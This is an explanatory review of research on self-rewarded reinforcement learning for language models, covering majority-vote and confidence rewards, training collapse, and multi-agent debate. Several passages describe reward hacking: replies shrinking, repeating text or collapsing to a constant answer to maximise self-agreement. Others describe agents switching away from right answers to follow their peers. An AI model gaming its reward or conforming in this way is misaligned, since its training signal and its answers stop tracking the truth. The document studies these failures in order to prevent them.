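*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) tested whether better settings or a different reward would prevent the collapse. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards that the model can generate itself. One of them, majority vote, compares different samples. The other four reward the model for confidence in each reply, which also tends to increase agreement.

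| Reward | What earns a high reward | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Token probabilities far from an even spread | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole reply | Very short replies |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy at each token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the tokens written | Repetition |

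The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, which favours short replies. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token reply has a probability of 0.36 and a 200-token reply has a probability of 0.00004. The two entropy rewards avoid this by averaging over the tokens, but a model can then improve its average by adding repeated text, which is very easy to predict.

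The majority vote and self-certainty held up best and did not collapse during the first pass through the data. He and colleagues then tuned the temperature, the size of each update batch, the penalty for moving away from the original model and the number of samples. Some settings delayed the decline considerably, but nearly every setting eventually led to one. When they combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, the model still collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

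They conclude that the collapse is a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem. The tuning makes this plausible, but most of it used one small model and one set of problems. One of their own runs also didn't collapse before it ended. In that run, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, received accurate rewards more than 80% of the time throughout its training on DAPO.

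Which reward works better is less certain than the pattern they share. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, self-certainty was the worse choice because it led to collapse in every setting, including one where the majority vote remained stable. Ye and colleagues found that training with self-certainty for ten passes ended in confident repetition. Self-certainty did better in tests by He and colleagues, possibly because they had tuned the settings separately for each reward.

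### How the starting model affects the collapse

Some models can train on the agreement reward for much longer than others before they collapse. In the DAPO runs by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200. They propose using the time to collapse as a test of a model. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with an answer key, and the test used less than a fifth of the computation that training required.

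In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, the majority-vote reward brought lasting improvement only to models specialised in mathematics. The researchers then trained two versions of a weaker model, Llama-3.2-3B, before applying the reward. They trained one on 43,500 solutions that included the full reasoning and the other on the same solutions without the reasoning. The first version improved under the reward, and improved more if it had also been trained beforehand on a large amount of mathematical text. The second did not improve substantially, even with that extra training.

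A larger model also declined more slowly. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with the majority reward for ten passes through MATH, and its accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8% before falling to 75.1%. This is the same pattern of a gain followed by a loss, though the model was still far from giving a constant answer. Its accuracy might have fallen further with more training.

### Small training sets and fixed votes

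Small training sets can prevent the collapse. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO, ranging from 32 problems to 16,384. Each run lasted 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Performance was stable with 128 problems or fewer, and the model collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller sizes with three different random selections, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

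With 32 problems, the model sees each one 600 times. It soon gives unanimous answers to all of them, leaving the updates almost nothing to reinforce. With 16,384 problems, it sees each one about once, so there are always new questions on which the samples disagree. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* suggests that this steady supply favours giving the same answer every time, the one habit that produces agreement on any question. He et al. also found that the model moved about twice as far from its original state with 512 problems as with 32.

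Test-time training often involves few questions, so it can avoid collapse for the same reason. When He and colleagues trained the model on the 40 problems of a mathematics contest, its accuracy improved and then stayed level. However, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained for ten passes over the 919 AIME problems without collapsing, so the limit of 128 problems is not a general rule.

A stable model can still be wrong about the questions it trained on. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps of training, the majority answer remained wrong on all 32, and agreement was still rising. Yet the model's accuracy improved on two other mathematics tests.

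The model cannot have learned the right answers to these problems from its votes, because the votes almost never contained them, so it must have learned something more general. He and colleagues cite other researchers who attribute early gains from such rewards to the model learning the expected answer format. Early improvement is therefore weak evidence that the majority answers were correct.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* also tests training on fixed votes. The original model votes once on every problem, and all later versions train to match the stored winning answers. This kept the training stable and reached about the same accuracy as the normal loop. A model that answers 1 to every question gets little reward under this rule, because the stored answers differ from one question to the next. Many of the stored answers are wrong, but the model can no longer shift them toward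 the answers it tends to give.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* also includes a test suggesting that errors that stay the same during training do less harm than errors that change. The test replaced part of the answer key with the model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when up to 70% of the key was wrong in this way. However, these runs lasted only about 500 steps, roughly as long as the majority reward took to ruin Qwen2.5-3B, so longer training with a faulty key might have done more damage.

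Another remedy is to train only on easier problems. In one experiment with self-rewarded training, the model trained on the third of the DAPO problems where its majority answer had the largest share of votes, which can be selected without an answer key. Accuracy held up for three passes through the data. The reward quickly rose close to its maximum and settled at about 0.9, leaving little to gain from further agreement. The researchers expect that the model could still collapse with more training.

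In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep all the questions but change the model less after close votes. A close vote might have gone the other way with different samples, so its winner is less reliable. Across five models and six tests, their method matched or beat the best existing one in 24 of 30 cases. It can't correct the model when a wrong answer wins the vote by a wide margin.

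### Masking the answer during updates

Ye and colleagues keep the agreement reward but block the easiest way to exploit it. Their method still calculates the reward by comparing final answers, then leaves the answer tokens, which the model writes inside a marked box, out of the update. When 12 wins the vote, the update makes the reasoning that led to 12 more likely without directly making the model more likely to write "12" in the box. To earn more reward, the model has to change its reasoning so that more samples reach the same answer.

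The method also changes the reward to the share of votes for a reply's answer, so the earlier answers of 12, 15 and 20 would earn 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8 instead of 1, 0 and 0. It gets more votes by showing the model every pair of its own solutions, in both orders, and having it write only a short final answer after each pair. With eight solutions, this adds 56 votes to the original eight without any more long replies.

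The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics, programming, following instructions and general knowledge:

| Model | Before training | Majority reward, at its best | Masked method | Answer key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

The masked method scored within 0.7 points of training with the answer key for all three models. Its lead over the majority reward looks small, at 0.3 to 2.6 points, because Ye and colleagues used a validation set with known answers to pick the best checkpoint before the majority reward caused a collapse. Without such a set, a developer could easily miss that checkpoint and end up with a useless model. The masked model remained stable for ten passes through the data.

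The most convincing evidence that the answer tokens matter comes from varying their weight in the update. With a quarter of the normal weight, training was about as stable as with none. With half, accuracy declined gradually, and with three quarters, it collapsed quickly. Removing the mask but keeping the other two changes also brought the collapse back. The extra votes improved the results slightly.

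Sampling more replies did not help much either. When Ye and colleagues left out the pairwise comparisons and increased the full replies from 8 to 64, the average score for Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed at 34.4, although training took five times as long. They attribute this to larger votes strengthening false majorities, but the scores are too close to show that the extra replies did harm.

Masking may not rule out collapse altogether, because the mask covers only the contents of the box. A model could still write "so the answer is 1" just before the box on every question. Ye and colleagues argue that a model could only move the problem into its reasoning by changing a large part of the text, which would incur a heavy penalty for departing from the original model, but adding this phrase would change very little. In their experiments, this did not happen in ten passes, and the reasoning of different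 samples did not become uniform, but it might happen with longer training or a weaker penalty.

Masking also doesn't make a wrong majority right, since reasoning that leads to a popular mistake still earns more reward than reasoning that leads to an unpopular truth. Nor is it enough simply to reward the reasoning instead of the answer. Ye and colleagues tested three rewards in which a separate model scored the reasoning, and accuracy fell from about 53% to nearly zero within 40 steps each time. (Rewards based on running a program or checking a calculation use evidence from outside the model and belong with the tool-checked votes discussed later.)

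The same shortcut exists in free text. On a writing test, Ye and colleagues rewarded a model for low entropy in the part of its reply marked as the answer. The model eventually wrote only three dots between the markers for nearly every request. With the answer masked, the model's score fell at first, then recovered and finished at 4.04. The unmasked version had scored 3.52 just before it collapsed. Another language model graded the writing, so the scores are only a rough guide to its quality.

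### What these models can show about ordinary sampling

A user who takes a majority vote over ten thousand answers from a finished model gives the model no reward, so the vote can't push it towards answering 1 to everything. We therefore can't use the speed of collapse in these experiments to estimate how often an ordinary majority vote is wrong. Audits on questions with known answers give better evidence.

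The experiments show that agreement and accuracy can move in opposite directions within one model. Qwen3-1.7B-Base became almost perfectly consistent while losing nearly all its accuracy, on the same kind of problems and with the same method of counting answers. So a developer comparing two versions of a model can't assume the more consistent one is better. But the early gains show that higher agreement can also accompany real improvement. He et al. found that training with the answer key also lowers entropy, but more slowly than training with the majority reward.

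These results apply most directly to models whose training includes a reward for agreement or confidence. Such a model may have learned to agree with itself in ways that don't depend on the question, so its unanimous answers need a separate check. For other models, the experiments show that a constant answer is possible, not that it is likely.

The studies also cover a narrow range of models and tasks. The models have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and mostly belong to the Qwen family, and the tasks are mainly mathematics and science questions with short answers that a program can compare. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* cites work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes improved models as much as correct ones, and notes that such results often don't carry over from Qwen to Llama. The size of the early gains may therefore depend on the model family. The 14-billion-parameter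 model declined more slowly, which suggests that larger models may be more resistant, but none of these studies used a model large enough to test this properly.

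## Why agreement training amplifies the first majority

In majority-vote training, each update makes the winning answer more likely to win the next vote. He et al. worked out how this affects a model's answers to a single question.

### One question, many updates

If the training objective includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the current model, the ideal next model has a simple form. It multiplies the probability of every reply that ends in the majority answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the majority answer had a share of p, its new share is:

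p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Take the earlier question on which a wrong answer has 50% of the probability, the right answer has 40% and another wrong answer has 10%. With β = 1.44, each update doubles the weight of the leading answer:

| Updates | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answer | Agreement rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 26.7% | 6.7% | 0.52 |
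| 2 | 80% | 16% | 4% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 88.9% | 8.9% | 2.2% | 0.80 |

The right answer stays four times as common as the other wrong answer, but both are disappearing. Real training uses a much smaller penalty, so an ideal update would give the majority answer nearly all the probability at once. In practice, each vote moves the model only part of the way there.

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share approaches 1 if the same answer wins every vote and every update raises its share, covering at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal update. The combined share of the other answers then shrinks geometrically, by a factor of up to e^(1/β) per update. Replies that end in the winning answer keep their original proportions relative to one another, so in theory the reasoning can stay varied while the answer becomes fixed.

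To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time. On each problem, the majority answer started with 7% to 15% of the samples, never changed, and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps. But each vote used 1,024 samples instead of the usual 8 to 32, which removes most of the chance variation in which answer wins.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems separately and tracked its greedy answer. After training, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. The training rewarded replies for having probable tokens, not for matching a majority, so the result supports the general idea of amplification but doesn't test the theorem.

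The theorem also assumes that the penalty is measured from the current model, which changes after every update. If the penalty is measured from the original model instead, each ideal update starts again from 50%, 40% and 10%, and the leading answer stays at 66.7%. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on models that learn from images and text without labels, proves that repeated exact optimisation with a fixed penalty weight changes nothing after the first update. A weak penalty still gives little protection. With β = 0.1, the first update alone would raise the leading answer from 50% to 99.995%.

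### When the early leader loses

When a vote uses few samples, the model's most probable answer may not win first. In the 50/40/10 example, the right answer wins a vote of eight samples about 38% of the time, if ties are broken at random. A few lucky wins at the start could put it ahead permanently.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often such reversals happen. In their simplest model, each answer has its own adjustable score, and ζ is the initial gap between the scores of the two leading answers. For small updates of size η, the chance that the runner-up eventually wins is approximately:

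P(runner-up wins) = P(Y > ζ / (σ√η))

Y is a standard normal random variable, and σ measures the accumulated noise in the votes. Halving the initial gap has the same effect as making the updates four times as large. Smaller updates favour the answer that starts ahead because more votes contribute to the outcome before either answer has a secure lead.

They tested their predictions by training three small models to answer ten-option multiple-choice questions with a single letter. They counted a question as decided once one letter reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, the models' answers did not change on any of the 1,792 questions after they were decided.

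The simple formula did badly on real models, because a model's parameters affect all its answers at once. When an update lowers the score of an unpopular option, it may also lower the score of one of the two leaders. Before any training, the researchers ran a simulation that included these side effects, and it predicted the winners much better. When they trained on 64 questions together, the initial leader won on 68% of them, compared with the 83% expected from separate training. So training reliably locks in an early majority, but on close questions the majority answer may not be the one the model preferred at the start.

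### What exploration can change

Developers often try to prevent collapse by adding exploration, meaning any term in the training objective that keeps probability spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang analyse how strong this term has to be. They mostly use an agreement reward, in which the reward for each answer is the probability p(a) that another sample matches it. The average reward is then Σ p(a)², the agreement rate. In the simplest version of the update, answers with a probability above the agreement rate become more likely and the others become less likely. In the 50/40/10 example, the agreement rate is 0.42, so even the right answer, at 0.40, becomes less likely.

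Now add a pull of strength c towards equal probabilities for all n possible answers. Hwang and Hwang prove that there are three regimes:

- If c is below 1/n, only distributions dominated by one answer are stable, and the answer that starts with the largest share almost always wins.
- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), every starting point leads to equal probabilities.
- Between these values, the outcome depends on where the model starts.

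With ten possible answers, the boundaries for the strength of the pull are 0.1 and about 0.28. Below 0.1, the winning answer ends with more than 90% of the probability. Between the boundaries, a model whose leading answer has 20% of the probability, with the rest spread evenly, needs a pull of about 0.18 to avoid collapse. If the leading answer has 40%, the model needs about 0.27, so collapse is easiest to prevent early. Above about 0.28, the model guesses at random, which is little better than collapse.

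A bonus for rare answers can preserve some variety without forcing all answers to be equally likely. Suppose each sample gets an extra reward of −c·ln(p), where p is the fraction of the group that gave the same answer. If seven of eight samples agree, each of them gets 1 + c·ln(8/7), while the dissenter gets c·ln 8. The dissenter gets more if c exceeds 1/ln 7, or about 0.51. But many training programs divide rewards by their standard deviation. Here, that roughly triples the reward gap between the majority and the dissenter, so a bonus added after the division must be about three times as large to have the same effect.

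Exploration that treats all answers alike does not change which answer leads. To overtake a wrong answer that starts ahead, the right answer would first have to become equally probable. But two equally probable answers get exactly the same update, so they would stay equal from then on. Hwang and Hwang prove that the order of the answers never changes. Their proof covers the average update for one question with its own separate scores, so chance variation in the votes and parameters shared with other questions can still cause reversals. On its own, exploration can only keep a correct minority answer available for another method to find.

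The rare-answer bonus was tested on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Without the bonus, the model collapsed onto one answer within 200 steps on 66% to 79% of the problems where it had not started near unanimity. With a bonus of 0.6 added before the division, it did so on at most 2%. The same bonus added after the division did not prevent collapse in any of the five runs.

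The bonus raised accuracy across many attempts but lowered it on a single attempt. With the bonus, at least one of 32 samples was right on 71.0% of the problems (pass@32), compared with 56.1% without it. A single sample was right 36.5% of the time (pass@1), compared with 48.1% without the bonus and 35.4% before training.

The extra right answers are useful only if something can pick them out. When a separate scoring model chose the best of 32 samples, its choice was right on 56.9% of the problems for the model trained with the bonus, 52.6% for the model trained without it, and 60.3% for the untrained model. On this deliberately difficult set, someone with a good scoring model would have done better without the training.

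### From separate majorities to one answer

A theory that covers one question at a time cannot explain why a model would answer 1 to everything. If the majority answers to four questions are 4, 9, 15 and 22, the theorem predicts four fixed and different answers, which is concentration within each question but not collapse across questions.

All questions use the same parameters, so an update for one question also affects the others. Hwang and Hwang saw this when they trained a single small set of added weights for 64 multiple-choice questions. After training, the model gave the same letter as the answer to most of them.

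Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a simple model of how this happens. Each question has two possible answers, + and −, and the log-odds of answering + to question i are:

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Each question has its own number uᵢ, but all questions share v, and λ sets how strongly v affects each answer. In a language model, v might represent a tendency to give short answers or a particular number. Because training averages over N questions, each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v receives a contribution from every question.

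If the model prefers + on half the questions and − on the other half, the two halves' contributions to v cancel. This balance is unstable while the model is unsure of its answers. With three samples per vote, the average push towards an answer with probability p is proportional to p(1 − p)(2p − 1). Suppose the model gives its preferred answer to each question 60% of the time. A small shared lean towards + raises this to about 65% on the + questions and lowers it to about 55% on the − questions. The pushes become 0.068 towards + and 0.025 towards −, so the lean grows.

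The same lean shrinks when models are confident. If they start at 90% and the lean moves them to 92% and 88%, training pushes towards + by 0.062 and towards − by 0.080, so the net push is against the lean. The lean shrinks if models start above about 79% and grows if they start below that.

The outcome is a race. Each question moves towards its own majority answer at a speed proportional to 1/N, while the shared lean grows at a speed proportional to λ², whatever the number of questions. With few questions, the model becomes confident in separate answers before the lean can matter. With many, the lean has time to overturn the questions that favoured the other answer. The critical number of questions is approximately:

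N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here δ is the size of the initial random lean, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. In simulations with λ = 0.1, the threshold was about 536 questions. Above it, agreement became almost perfect while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. This threshold resembles the one He and colleagues found between 128 and 512 problems. The match is not evidence for the theory, because changing λ moved the simulated threshold to values from 60 to 5,750.

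The better evidence comes from a small neural network that Ding trained to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. The ordinary network often collapsed onto one answer, especially with more questions. A second version processed each input twice, once with the halves swapped, and subtracted one result from the other, which cancelled any general preference for + or −. This version never collapsed, but nearly every run collapsed when Ding added a strong shared preference back in.

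Ding did not test a pretrained language model. Measurements taken before training were poor at predicting which networks would collapse, and one network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Rewarding the network for using both answers equally often stopped it from always giving the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers came to follow another pattern unrelated to the task.

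### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Shared parameters can also let a model become more accurate than the votes it trains on. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model separately on six problems, with most rewards going to wrong replies, and its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Those two were favourable choices, because they were the ones that had improved when the model trained on them directly. Still, the result agrees with the earlier run, in which training on 32 problems with wrong majorities also improved accuracy on other problems.

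Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this is normal. A training update adds up contributions from a whole batch of questions, often hundreds. On a question where the majority is right, the majority reward and a reward based on the true answer make identical contributions. The two updates can therefore differ only because of questions on which the majority is wrong. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

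G_vote = (1 − s)·G_true + E

G_true is the update from true answers. s measures shrinkage, which slows learning (or speeds it up, if s is negative) without changing its direction. E is misdirection, the part of the update perpendicular to G_true.

The combined error stays small if the errors on different questions point in unrelated directions. Suppose 64 questions in a batch have wrong majorities, and each contributes an error of length 1. The errors add up to a length of about 8 if their directions are random, but 64 if they all point the same way. The true answers do share a direction, so as the batch grows, their combined contribution grows faster than that of scattered errors.

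Wilson and colleagues measured this on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored the same replies with a majority-vote reward and a true-answer reward, then compared the directions of the resulting updates. Even two true-answer updates have cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84 when they use different questions, so the researchers corrected for this variation. The corrected cosine between majority-vote and true-answer updates was between 0.997 and 1.013 for every model, which is 1 within the margin of error.

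When a model trains on many questions at once, a wrong majority on one question has little influence even on that question. At batch sizes of 64 to 128, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority, yet the combined update was expected to improve accuracy on 82% of them. In training on one problem at a time, there are no other questions to offset a wrong majority.

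The most direct test corrupted the true labels on purpose. Wilson and colleagues flipped some labels for replies from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either at random or by a rule that marked the longest right replies as wrong and the shortest wrong replies as right. The table gives the corrected cosine with the true update:

| Labels flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
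| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Randomly flipping 30% of the labels shrinks the expected update to 40% of its size but doesn't change its direction. Flipping the same number by the shared rule turns the update slightly away from the true one. Majority votes gave the wrong label to 7.5% of these replies, and the resulting update had a cosine of 0.997 with the true one. A reward for confident answers, which favours the same kind of reply on every question, reached only 0.90.

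These comparisons exclude questions where the replies were all right or all wrong, because true labels give no update there. When every reply is wrong, a majority vote can still reward a wrong answer. Those errors should also cancel out if they are scattered too, but the cosines do not show whether they are.

### Similar updates, different results

Nearly identical updates produced models of different quality. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once rewarding the majority answer and once rewarding the true answer. After 20 steps, single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 had risen 24 points with the majority reward and 26 with true answers. But the accuracy of a 64-sample vote had risen from 74.7% to only 77.2% with the majority reward, and to 84.5% with true answers. Majority training had mostly moved single-sample accuracy closer to what voting achieved before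 training.

Training did correct some majorities. After training, the majority was right on 13 of the 66 hard test problems where the original model's majority had been wrong, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from updates for other questions. This is possible because shared parameters break the symmetry that Hwang and Hwang's proof depends on.

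Part of the gap between the two models may come from small errors that build up over time. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors of different updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward. This weak alignment was enough for the errors to accumulate faster than random ones would. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not clearly close the gap, as one would expect if the remaining errors don't cancel within a batch.

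The measurements also stop after twenty steps, which cover at most 5,120 of about 29,000 training problems. The collapses in the previous section often took hundreds of steps. Wilson and colleagues therefore studied the period when majority rewards usually work, and their results do not contradict the later failures.

When a model has a default answer, its errors share a common direction. If 0 wins the vote on many unrelated questions, as it did for Qwen2.5-3B, each vote makes the same final answer more likely. Ye and colleagues observed the start of such a shift when wrong majorities in their training run increasingly favoured one answer. Scattered errors probably cancel at first, then a slight shared preference grows and the errors reinforce one another. But the studies that measured the direction of errors in language models did not follow a run to collapse, so this sequence is an inference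 from separate experiments.

The accounts also lead to conflicting advice about training data. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions, because repeating the same ones lets errors accumulate. But in the runs by He and colleagues, repeating a few problems kept the model stable. Repetition can entrench wrong answers to a few questions without spreading one answer to all of them, so the advice may concern two different risks. Testing this would require varying both the batch size and the number of distinct questions over long training runs, which no experiment here does.

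## Debate and conversation between instances

Early answers can also reinforce themselves without any training, because instances in a debate or conversation read one another's output before they write again.

### A debate as an urn

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a simple mathematical description of a debate between identical agents, here instances of one model. Each agent holds some points for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the agent's points. After each round, every agent looks at all the answers, including its own, and adds one point to an answer for each time it appeared. The rule resembles Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour.

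Suppose five agents face a question with two options, and each starts with two points for the right answer and one for the wrong answer. Each is therefore right with probability 2/3. The first round adds five points, for a total of eight:

| Right answers among the five | Chance | Each agent's new probability of being right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 4.1% | 0.375 |
| 2 | 16.5% | 0.500 |
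| 3 | 32.9% | 0.625 |
| 4 | 32.9% | 0.750 |
| 5 | 13.2% | 0.875 |

The new probabilities, weighted by their chances, still average 2/3. A lucky round makes the agents more accurate, an unlucky one makes them less so, and the two effects cancel. Choi and colleagues prove that the average stays the same in every round if each agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it listens to. Identical agents that all read one another always meet this condition.

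In the example, debate raises agreement without making either agent more likely to be right. Two agents agree with probability 0.56 before the debate, 0.59 on average after one round and 0.61 after five. The majority of five agents is right 79% of the time when they answer independently, but 76% of the time after one round of debate, because the same small sample of answers has influenced all five.

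Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven tests, using five copies of a small model. The debates also ended in a vote. The table gives average accuracy:

| Model | One agent | Debate, two rounds | Debate, five rounds | Vote without debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.3% | 67.6% | 72.4% |

Voting alone did better than debate for both models, but with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, voting and debate tied on grade-school mathematics (94% each). Debate did slightly better on medical questions when the copies had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist (84% against 82%).

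The urn model's agents count answers without weighing the arguments for them, even though comparing arguments is the main reason to hold a debate. Real debates can also do worse than the model predicts. On simple arithmetic, a single Qwen copy was right 81% of the time and a vote among the copies was right 99% of the time, but after five rounds of debate the group was right only 67% of the time. The urn model doesn't explain a drop that large, because it predicts that debate leaves average accuracy unchanged.

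Choi and colleagues also tried to improve the debates by making agents keep an answer that matched the previous majority, or adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. These changes raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 71% to between 75% and 76%, still slightly below plain voting. Locking in every right answer as soon as it appeared raised the average to 83%, but that requires an answer key.

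### When debate can favour the truth

For debate to improve accuracy on average, right answers must have more influence than their numbers alone would give them. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that confidence can provide this extra influence. In its version of the urn model, agents rate their confidence from 0 to 10, and a confident answer adds more points than a hesitant one. Suppose that in the earlier example agents give right answers with a confidence of 8, adding 0.8 points, and wrong ones with a confidence of 4, adding 0.4. One round then raises the average probability of being right from 0.67 to 0.73. If agents are just as confident in wrong answers, this gain disappears, and if they are more confident in them, debate lowers accuracy. Ding's audit found many questions on which samples agreed strongly on a wrong answer, so confidence based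 on a model's own consistency would often be no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Selecting for diversity changes which answers enter the debate. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers and started the debate with the five that differed most. This raised the chance that at least one starting answer was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Selecting for diversity helps most when the right answer is rare. If nine of the ten samples give the same wrong answer, five random ones miss the right answer half the time, while the diverse selection always includes it. But if seven samples are right and the other three give different wrong answers, the diverse selection contains only two right answers, compared with an average of 3.5 in a random selection. Zhu and colleagues' proof that diversity helps depends on the assumption that additional distinct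 answers never reduce the chance of success, and the second case shows why that assumption can fail. The natural link between diversity and success is also very weak. Across 26,624 debates per model, the correlation between the number of distinct starting answers and the gain from debate was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

The two methods together beat voting for both models on all eight tests, by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points. But the confidence method required extra training that the voting models did not receive. A fairer comparison is with models that learned to pick the best answer from a diverse set without using confidence. The confidence method beat these in 15 of 16 comparisons, often narrowly, so training explains part of the gain but probably not all of it.

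*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares the urn model with a theory in which debate can beat voting. The theory assumes that at least one agent starts with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative. Given this and its other assumptions, the agents are more likely to be right in the next round than they would be without such a response. The paper therefore proposes a method in which one agent leads and consults another only when the probabilities of its answer tokens suggest that it is unsure. This uses about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent, far fewer than a full debate.

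Such designs depend on whether an agent can recognise a right answer. Hu points out in *One Axis, No Brake* that changing an answer does harm exactly when the original answer was right. A filter that blocks only harmful changes would therefore have to identify which original answers were right. In one of Hu's tests, Qwen2.5-7B correctly said that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. After learning that three peers had chosen the reverse, it switched to their answer.

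Hu tested signals such as stated confidence, token probabilities and internal activations in six model families. When one first answer was right and the other wrong, the best signal ranked the right one higher 64% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and test, compared with 50% by chance. Peers shared their choices and sometimes their confidence, but no arguments. The limit applies to filters that use information already in the model, and an argument that contains new evidence could still help.

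### Debates that end in unanimous error

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, measured how often models that first disagree end up agreeing on a wrong answer. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) answered ten-option questions in eight subjects, including mathematics, law and psychology. Each then revised its answer three times after reading a summary of the others' reasoning and confidence.

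The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions. By the end, they had all agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of these, or 23.9%. More than half of these errors were already unanimous after the first revision. The rate of unanimous errors was highest in law (34.8%) and lowest in mathematics (12.1%).

Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the disputed questions ended in correct unanimity, but their totals give a range. Of all 4,158 questions, 3,434 ended in correct unanimity, 586 in wrong unanimity and 138 without unanimity. Between 1,356 and 1,494 of the disputed questions (69% to 76%) ended in correct unanimity, depending on how many of those 138 were disputed at the start. When a dispute ended in unanimity, the shared answer was therefore right about three-quarters of the time.

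Unanimity was much more reliable when the models had agreed from the start. Only 117 of those 2,195 questions, about 5%, ended in unanimous error. Disputed questions are harder, so debate may not have caused the difference. But the final answers alone don't show whether the models agreed from the start, so it is worth recording the answers they gave before reading one another's.

Debate also improved the accuracy of the majority answer in every subject in this study, with gains ranging from 0.8 points in psychology to 12.4 in engineering. Some of this gain may have come from additional reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 revised its engineering answers alone, its accuracy rose from 58.4% to 78.3%, close to the group's final 80.0%.

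Average accuracy can hide large gains and losses, as it did in Hu's groups. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, groups in which most agents started with the right answer reached a correct consensus 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the run, compared with 0% to 32% for groups that started mostly wrong. In the urn model, a group with 30% right answers would keep that share on average, but Hu's agents followed the majority much more strongly. The turning point came when somewhat more than a third of the agents started with the right answer.

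Increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 made no difference. Groups of different models scored 60% to 66% on TruthfulQA, below the 71% to 77% of their best member. This is consistent with the results of Zhu and colleagues, who made the starting answers more varied, because different models can still start with the same wrong answer. It helped to break up the false consensus before an agent saw it. Agents abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when their peers all gave the same wrong answer as when the peers were divided.

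### What a consensus leaves out

If agents drop an objection to reach agreement, whoever makes the final decision loses the evidence behind that objection. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, prove that an ideal judge can never do better with a transcript containing only the points of agreement than with the full debate. The judge does strictly worse whenever a discarded objection would have changed the verdict.

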